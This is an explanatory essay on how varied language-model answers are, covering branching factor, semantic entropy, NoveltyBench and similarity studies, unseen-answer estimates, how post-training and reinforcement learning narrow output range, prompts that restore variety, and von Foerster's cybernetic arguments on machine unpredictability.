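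The branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which has no subject. Subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, although fewer continuations make sense once a story has a hero and a setting.

The team therefore tested whether the model's own text was the cause. They let a model answer normally, then ran it again with the first 30 or 60 tokens replaced by random ones, and measured the branching factor from that point. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added tokens of its own. Base models and assistants both showed this pattern, though the assistants' values were lower throughout and fell back faster. One assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had such a low branching factor from the start that noise obscured the pattern.

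More natural surprises had a similar effect. In one scenario, a model directing a warehouse robot along a corridor received a message about the robot's progress. The model's next step had a higher branching factor when the message reported that a cart was blocking the way than when it reported no problems. The effect was weakest, and sometimes almost absent, in the assistants with the heaviest post-training. In another task, lists of forbidden words also tended to raise the branching factor, even though more restrictions might be expected to leave less choice.

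Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that the narrowing depends on what the model reads, though the researchers do not claim to know the mechanism. A model writing an essay without interruption reads mostly its own words, while one working with websites or other software keeps receiving outside text, which can widen its choices again. Yang and colleagues also note that the branching factor can rise from one token to the next even in an ordinary answer.

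### Counting meanings

Many of the 80 million texts would be the same answer in different words, but the branching factor doesn't distinguish rewordings from different answers. Yang and colleagues give the example of two near-synonyms that each have a probability of one half and lead to almost identical continuations. The branching factor at that step is 2, but the choice barely changes the meaning. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other leads to a completely different text, the branching factor is close to 1, although choosing the rare token would change the text far more.

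Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure a model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer rather than the wording. They count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as one answer. Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and groups two together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution over these groups.

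*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a simple version of the procedure. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. A group's probability is its share of the sampled answers.

Suppose that ten answers to a question about France's capital are all worded differently, but seven mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille. The effective number of texts is 10. The entropy of the meanings is 1.16 bits, so the effective number of meanings is 2.2. The entropy of the texts equals the entropy of the meanings plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning, so the effective numbers multiply. Here, 2.2 meanings times 4.5 wordings gives 10 texts. The answers to another question might have 80 million effective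 texts but only two equally likely meanings, each with 40 million effective wordings.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as false claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning, than a randomly chosen right answer about 79% of the time. The figure was only 69% for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers.

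Questions with many good answers need a different test. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 requests that people would answer in many ways, such as "Tell me a riddle". They wrote 100 and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each request at temperature 1 and counted how many were distinct. Two answers count as distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

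| Model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 |

Most of the large models gave about two or three distinct answers. The smallest models gave more, though not always good ones. Llama 3.2 1B scored lower than GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality.

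Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times for the best car to buy in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, it named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. Eight of the researchers answered the same questions and gave eight different cars and seven different mathematicians. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since one person asked eight times would probably keep recommending the same car. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether a model should resemble one person or a crowd.

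When the team left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave about as many distinct answers as the eight people did. Rewording the question or telling the model to be original helped much less.

The results seem easy to reproduce. GPT-4o mini scored 2.62 in December 2025 on Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, compared with 2.65 in the original study. Scores for newer models are harder to find. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares many models on several creativity tests, but has no NoveltyBench scores for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models or Google's Gemini 2.5.

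### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can get more variety by asking several models if one tends to repeat itself. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and their main results cover 25 models.

They measured similarity with embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and identical texts score 1. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Even at temperature 2, with a sampling method designed to increase variety, it was above 0.8 in 61% of cases.

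Answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from the same model, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

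For the request "Write a metaphor about time", the team plotted all 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. The answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

A flat map hides most of the differences that the embeddings record, so it cannot show that the 25 models have only two metaphors between them. Answers picked at random from the whole collection had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most such pairs respond to different requests, and any two metaphors about time will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues say this comparison is only a guide to the scale. Without scores for human answers to the same requests, the study cannot establish how much more alike the models are than people. The identical mottos are stronger evidence that the models give similar answers.

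### Answers that have not yet appeared

Ten or fifty samples may miss many of the answers that a model could give. Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to work out how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. One of their tools, the Good-Turing estimate, works for answers too. It relies on those that have appeared exactly once. If there are f1 of these in a sample of n, the estimated probability that the next answer will be new is

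f1/n

To see why, suppose any one of the answers in the sample had come last. It would have been new at that point only if it appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of a fraction f1/n of the answers.

Suppose a model suggests a name for a dog 20 times. It says Luna eight times, Max four times, Milo and Coco twice each, and four other names once each. The sample contains eight different names, and the estimated chance that the next suggestion will be new is 4/20, or 20%.

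The result depends on what counts as the same answer. If the model wrote a 100-token paragraph about each name, all 20 paragraphs would probably be different, and the estimated chance of a new paragraph would be 100%. A forecaster could then be almost certain that the next paragraph would be new and still expect it to recommend Luna.

Estimating the total number of possible answers is harder than estimating the chance that the next one is new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called capture-recapture, which also uses f2, the number of items seen exactly twice. It estimates the number of unseen items as f1²/(2 × f2). For the dog names, this is 16/4, or four more names and a total of 12. The version the team prefers in practice, f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), gives only two more names, for a total of 10. Both formulas estimate the minimum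 number of unseen names, and a sample of 20 is too small to choose between them.

Spangher and colleagues apply the method to prompts rather than answers. They collect short instructions that improve a model's performance on a task, such as "no filler words" for judging whether a text is concise, and estimate how many useful instructions they have not yet found. They warn that the estimate covers only instructions their search methods would eventually find. The same limit applies to answers. The 20 dog names are some evidence about further samples from the same prompt at the same temperature, but none about the names the model would give if the user asked for a Welsh one.

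Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a related method to the models' answers. Their smoothed Good-Turing estimate combines the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on, up to six, eight or ten times. It predicts how many new items would appear in a further sample of answers a hundred times as large. They asked nine models to list 20 mathematical theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases.

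GPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. But a larger share of GPT-4o's list was rare items, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5. All the models repeatedly named a few famous results, including the Pythagorean theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

The team also asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it would find appealing if it could dream like a human, then grouped similar replies. The number of distinct answers varied greatly between models.

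| Model | Different jobs in 1,000 answers | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 770 | 3,386 |
| GPT-4o | 409 | 1,680 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 133 | 543 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 10 |

The estimated totals are much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of their data on theorems and diseases and predicting what the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended to at most three times the size of the visible sample. The totals in the table extend the method to a hundred times the sample.

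Very large samples give more direct evidence that rare answers exist. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and concluded that the models can write novel poems but seldom do. The poems were often repetitive, especially for common forms and subjects, but some were varied, and for unusual prompts the variety approached that of human poets. A test with ten samples would mostly find repetitive poems.

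### A random name, counted several ways

An informal experiment from early 2026 shows how much the number of distinct answers can differ even when each answer is a single word. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Benji Smith asked five of Anthropic's Claude models for a random male or female name. Smith used 72 versions of the request, some of which encouraged variety or placed random words or characters before the question, and ran each about 100 times on every model, collecting 37,500 answers in total.

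| | Answers | Different names | Entropy in bits | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models and requests | 37,500 | 1,680 | 7.1 | 137 |
| Sonnet 4.5, all requests | 7,500 | 214 | 4.47 | 22 |
| Haiku 4.5, its most varied request | 92 | 71 | 5.98 | 63 |
| Opus 4.5, plain request for a male name | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row shows how one model answers one question, while the top row combines five models and 72 requests. Opus 4.5 returned "Marcus" 100 times out of 100, even though Smith left sampling on. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new name is zero, but 100 answers cannot rule out rare alternatives. A model that returned some other name 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of returning "Marcus" 100 times in a row.

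The request that drew the most varied answers from Haiku 4.5 began with four random words and asked for a female name from any culture or period. Of the 92 answers, 21 repeated an earlier name, so at least 50 of the 71 different names appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next name would be new is therefore at least 50/92, or 54%. The effective number of answers, 63, is probably too low, since a sample of 92 could never give a figure above 92.

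Small changes to the request had large effects on the variety of answers. Placing a few ordinary words before the question increased variety more than a long string of random characters did. Asking the models to imagine all the world's names as equally likely more than doubled the number of different names overall, but it made Sonnet 4.5's answers less varied. Their entropy fell from 3.9 bits to 3.1, or from about 15 effective names to 9. When asked for a female name in this way, with no random text before the request, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" all 105 times.

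The models' most common answers also differed. When asked for female names, Haiku 4.5 gave Sophie most often and Opus 4.6 gave Lorraine. This is some evidence against all models converging on the same answers, since these five come from one company and might be expected to be more alike than most.

Smith required every answer to be in JSON, a strict data format that software can read easily. The format may have reduced the variety. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models give much less varied answers when they must use a structured format. The same models might name more people in ordinary conversation.

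### Where one answer ends and another begins

Even for names, someone has to decide what counts as a different answer. Smith counted Sophie and Sophia as two names because their spelling differs. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a horse, it suggested both "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist", which most people would consider the same suggestion. Merging answers can never raise the entropy, so it can't raise the effective number either.

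Rules that group answers by meaning also have difficult cases. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Most users would consider the two answers the same, but a lawyer checking a contract might need the day.

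Other methods use a numerical threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers together if the similarity of their embeddings is above 0.75. Li and colleagues set their threshold from the typical distance between neighbouring answers. When they moved it, they found that the share of the estimated total that had already appeared stayed between 20% and 25% for most models. Inspect Evals lets users adjust how different two answers must be before NoveltyBench counts them separately.

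NoveltyBench uses a small language model, trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of answers, to decide whether two answers are distinct. On another 100 pairs, the model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, though an appendix gives 71%. The difference between scores of 2.6 and 2.9 may therefore mean little for a single request, but the gap between two distinct answers and six is hard to attribute to such errors.

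Story A may resemble story B, and B may resemble story C, even though A and C have little in common. A program that compares each new answer with only one member of a group can therefore group the same answers differently depending on their order.

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A novelist looking for a character's name would count Sophie, Sophia and Emma as three suggestions, but a researcher checking whether a model favours Western names could reasonably count them as one.

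## Whether training widens or narrows the range of answers

A trained model can do far more than an untrained one, but that doesn't necessarily make its answer to a given question harder to predict. A model's repertoire is everything it can do across all inputs, while its range of answers is how varied its answers to one question are. A pocket calculator has a huge repertoire, since it can add any two numbers that fit on its display, but it gives only one answer to each sum. A language model with random weights can do nothing useful, yet it could reply to any question with any string of tokens. Training widens the model's repertoire and narrows its range of answers, though not to a single answer per question.

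### From random weights to an assistant

Before training, a model has small random weights, which give every token a roughly equal score. Its next-token distribution is therefore almost flat, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its branching factor is close to 100,000. Training on text reduces the branching factor to a small fraction of that. A base model has learned, for example, that "My favourite season is" is usually followed by the name of a season and hardly ever by "carburettor".

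Post-training narrows the choice further. Yang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them, mainly in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. The assistants' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times lower. At the first positions of some answers, the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2, so a model that had about a dozen plausible ways to begin nearly always began the same way after post-training. In the Llama models, post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

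The gap between a base model and its assistant shows more clearly under looser sampling settings. On science questions at temperature 0.6, the Llama-3-70B base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and its assistant 1.28, because the low temperature had already removed most of the choice from both. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and stopped removing unlikely tokens, the base model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5%. The assistant's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%, because it had few plausible alternatives to sample.

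### Which stage narrows the answers

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

Few developers release the versions of a model that come between these stages. The Allen Institute for AI did so for OLMo-2, and Yang and colleagues measured how its branching factor changed on a story-writing task. In the model with 7 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, preference training had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

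They also measured a series of models from another public project. The table gives the results, with an untrained model for comparison. The last column assumes that the branching factor stays the same throughout the answer.

| | Branching factor | Effective number of texts of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (in theory) | 100,000 | 10^500 |
| Base model | 4.05 | 10^61 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 10^37 |
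| After preference training | 2.17 | 10^34 |

DPO and an older reinforcement-learning method, PPO, both ended at 2.17.

Other studies link the loss of variety to preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared five pairs of models with 7 billion weights. In most pairs, only one model had received preference training on top of fine-tuning. They had each model simulate a population of 150 people and name the colour it associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". In this and a second task, the models with preference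 training generally gave less varied answers, and no model's answers were as varied as people's.

The training data may explain why the studies disagree. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three lines of training that began with the same base model of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. The Think line was trained to reason at length on examples written by only two other models. The Instruct line used examples from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero line used reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning or preference training beforehand. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the team sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

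| | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to remove. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on the broader examples restored some of the lost variety. Fine-tuning can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found changes in both directions, with some models starting out with answers more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

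RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less reliable. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%.

Training made Olmo 3's stories less varied in meaning even though their wording became more varied. On a story-writing task, the variety of Think's word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the team's scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Another model, used as a judge, rated Think's stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

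Some of the lost variety was mistakes. A base model that gives five different answers to an arithmetic problem is more varied than an assistant that is always right, but four of those answers are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

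These figures come from a small model. The developers of the leading commercial models do not release the base versions, so outsiders cannot measure how much variety post-training removed. They can only show that the finished models often give a narrow range of answers, as in the experiment where Claude Opus 4.5 chose "Marcus" as a random name 100 times out of 100. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that over 94% of requests for a choice among equally likely options returned the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the top two scores was more than 14, which makes the leading option over a million times as likely as the next. Even at temperature 2, it would be about 1,100 times as likely.

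### The nudging experiment

Yang and colleagues suspected that post-training narrows answers largely by changing how they begin. Assistants often open with stock words such as "Sure", and even a base model may have only a few likely ways to continue a text that starts like that.

One experiment used a procedure called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, a much smaller assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied one word, and then the base model continued. Most of these nudges came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly. The small assistant's abilities are unlikely to explain the drop, since it supplied only a few words to a much larger model.

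The result supports the idea that the base model already contains narrow paths, where few continuations are likely, and that a few words are enough to steer it onto one. It doesn't show that post-training works only in this way, because the assistant also supplied the words where the base model was least certain, which directly removed some of the widest choices.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, reached a similar conclusion using prompts alone. They gave base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families example answers and hints about what the new answer should contain. The base models' answers then resembled the assistants' as closely as the assistants' resembled one another. The hints supplied part of the content, but the base models could evidently write like assistants without any change to their weights. For the open-ended questions in this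 study, post-training seems to have selected from what the base model could already write and added little.

### Why post-training narrows answers

One cause is that training rewards the best answer, even when others are nearly as good. A model that wanted only the highest average reward would give the top-scoring answer every time. The usual penalty for moving far from the old distribution softens this effect. In the ideal result, each answer's new probability is proportional to

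p × e^(r/β)

where p is its old probability, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two jokes start out equally likely and receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. If β is 0.1, the first joke becomes e^3, or about 20, times as likely as the other, although the raters thought it only slightly funnier. (The numbers are invented.)

The raters' taste may add to this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar, easy-to-process text, so preference data favours typical answers even when others are just as good. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model gave it. The raters tended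 to find the more typical answer more helpful.

The team models this preference by adding α ln p to an answer's true reward, where α measures the strength of the taste for typical text. Its estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. If several answers are equally good, the formula above then makes their new probabilities proportional to

p^(1 + α/β)

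This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier example of the seasons, if α were five times β, the probability of "spring" would rise from 0.4 to 0.84, even though the raters thought all four seasons were equally good answers.

Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the measured effect could therefore be a preference for better writing. The theory also cannot explain the narrowing during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preferences between answers. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety at that stage.

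The simplest explanation for why fine-tuning narrows a model's answers is that the model imitates its examples, including their lack of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one case to its source. An open model kept writing stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias, and they found 3,053 stories with this pattern in its post-training data. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied answers to take their examples from several models with different training.

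### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reasoning models also learn from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could sometimes solve. The dispute is therefore about which problems the model can solve, as well as the range of its answers.

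Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90% on six problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

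Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

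With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap, so less random sampling does not fully explain the loss.

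Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. The distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, which suggests it had learned methods the base model lacked.

A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), challenged the conclusion about reinforcement learning by following individual problems instead of the overall score. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others that the base model had solved. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so pass@256 could fall even though the model had learned to solve new problems. When the model learned only from the hardest group of problems, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

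Failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 in a row. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, but too rarely for the test to detect.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on familiar steps could let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed in more than a third of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

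On this account, the two sides are partly describing the same change. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews the dispute, calls it unresolved but suggests that the result depends on how close a problem is to the limit of the base model's ability. Under this view, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens solutions that the model already finds, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond those it can solve. The order of the training problems could then matter, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes using a curriculum to get past the base model's limits. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and expected that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might do better.

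### Getting the variety back

By changing the prompt, a user can recover much of the variety that post-training hides. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that asks for several answers together with their probabilities, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In Tulu 3, a family of open models with 70 billion weights, the variety of answers to an ordinary prompt fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. With the new prompt, it stayed at about 15%. In tests on other models, factual accuracy stayed about the same, and the models refused harmful requests almost as often as before.

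Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state", an ordinary prompt repeated 100 times produced 10% of the correct answers on average. Asking for lists raised this to 64%, and also asking for probabilities raised it to 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent gain from asking for probabilities. In its test, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities.

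A varied list can still be predictable. When asked 100 times for a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times and named only two states in all. With the new prompt, it gave 100 answers in five lists of 20, naming 20 states in all and California five times. The prompt made each reply more varied, but the five lists must have contained much the same states.

Developers can also preserve variety by changing the training. In the public project that Yang and colleagues studied, an iterative form of DPO kept some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed. The iterative form repeatedly collects preferences about the model's latest answers, and the team suggests that this exposes the model to possibilities that a fixed set of pairs leaves out. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that favour good but rare answers when choosing the training pairs,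 or that reward novelty directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens to the prompt, each of which leads the model to a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control the variety, and it keeps the model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning, which stalls if every attempt is the same. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovered variety without new training by putting some of the base model's original layers back into the assistant.

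### Fewer answers that each say more

Lake and colleagues argue that counting distinct answers can exaggerate what a user loses. They asked the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version 434 questions on disputed subjects, sampling five answers to each. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often disagreed. The chat version more often presented both sides, and did so consistently, so its answers were more alike even though each covered more of the debate.

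They also looked for useful points that the base model made and the chat version left out. On a set of 50 open-ended questions, the base model's answers with the most new content tended to be unhelpful, and the chat version already covered most of the content of the helpful ones. This is partly because the chat version wrote more; its answers to the disputed questions were about 11 times as long. GPT-4 made most of the judgments, and Llama 2 is now an old model.

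A single long answer can replace several short ones when the user wants information, but it is less useful to someone who wants a story or a name. The Olmo 3 results show a real loss in such cases, because the stories became more alike in meaning even as their quality improved.

### Model size

Comparisons between large and small models can mix up the effects of size and training. In NoveltyBench, the smallest assistants gave the most distinct answers, but developers may train their large and small models differently. Comparisons of base models partly avoid this problem. On science questions at temperature 0.6, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.35 for a Llama base model with 8 billion weights and 1.31 for one with 70 billion. The corresponding assistants had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28. Size made about as much difference as post-training here, and both differences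 were small.

At temperature 1, post-training had a much larger effect, and model size and the detail in the prompt were the next most important influences for news articles and exam questions. For stories, the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mattered more than size. Newer models do not always have a narrower range of answers. When asked to list theorems, GPT-4o named fewer different ones than the older GPT-3.5, but its estimated total was higher.

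Larger models may also have more variety that a prompt can bring out. In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the new prompt as their smaller versions did.

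## Whether a vast number of possibilities makes a system unpredictable

The argument's third premise is that nobody can predict behaviour that nobody can list or test. The premise doesn't mention language models, so if it is true, it should hold for any machine with enough possible inputs and outputs. The best case for it comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and concerns machines much simpler than a language model.

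### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, made this case in several essays in *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He uses "machine" to mean any fixed set of rules that turns inputs into outputs. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. His example is a box that replaces the letters of a four-letter alphabet, turning A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. There are 24 such codes, and an outsider can identify the box's code by trying each letter once.

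A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which can change every time the machine runs. Two rules describe it:

output = f(input, state)

next state = g(input, state)

The same input can therefore give different outputs at different times, although nothing about the machine is random.

Von Foerster gives the example of an animal that repeatedly comes to a fork in a maze. The animal has eight internal states. In states 1 to 4, it turns left and gets an electric shock, which moves it to the next state. In states 5 to 8, it turns right and gets food, which leaves its state unchanged. An animal that starts in state 3 will turn left twice and then turn right forever.

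Someone who knows the rules and the starting state can predict every turn, but someone who knows only the rules and thinks all eight starting states are equally likely can give only probabilities.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right turn | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |

The probabilities reflect the observer's ignorance, since the animal's path is fixed from the start. By the fifth trial even this observer can predict the turn with certainty.

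An outsider who doesn't know the rules has a harder task. If a box has one lamp and one on-off switch, the lamp could follow four fixed rules: always on, always off, the same as the switch, or the opposite. Von Foerster allows the box as many internal states as there are rules, so four here. Two switch settings and four states make eight combinations, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible tables of outputs. Each extra switch increases this number enormously, even without counting the possible rules for changing state.

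| Switches | Internal states | Combinations of setting and state | Possible tables of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,048 | 3 × 10^616 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 10^315,653 |

A letter-replacing box with 24 internal states has 4^96 possible tables, or about 6.3 × 10^57. Von Foerster points out that checking them all at one per microsecond would take longer than the age of the universe. He concludes that such machines are deterministic, but "for all practical reasons they are unpredictable".

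### Why counting the candidates is misleading

W. Ross Ashby, a British neurophysiologist who worked in von Foerster's laboratory, built a small box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. He gave it to some graduate students and told them to work out its rules by the next day. They were still trying at six in the morning. Ashby then told them how many sets of rules were possible, a number von Foerster recalls as 10^126. The number seems to be nearer 10^19, since there are 16 combinations of input and state, and each can lead to any of four outputs and any of four next states.

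Picking out one answer from 10^19 candidates is easier than it sounds, because a good question eliminates a large share of them at once. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million, and 64 can pick out one from 10^19.

The Enigma cipher machine, which Germany used in the Second World War, was non-trivial in von Foerster's sense. Each key press turned a rotor, so the same letter came out differently the next time. The army's version had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, more than the number of candidates for Ashby's box. Allied codebreakers still repeatedly worked out the day's setting. They knew how the machine was wired and could often guess a phrase in the message. They also knew that Enigma never encoded a letter as itself, which let them rule out many settings quickly.

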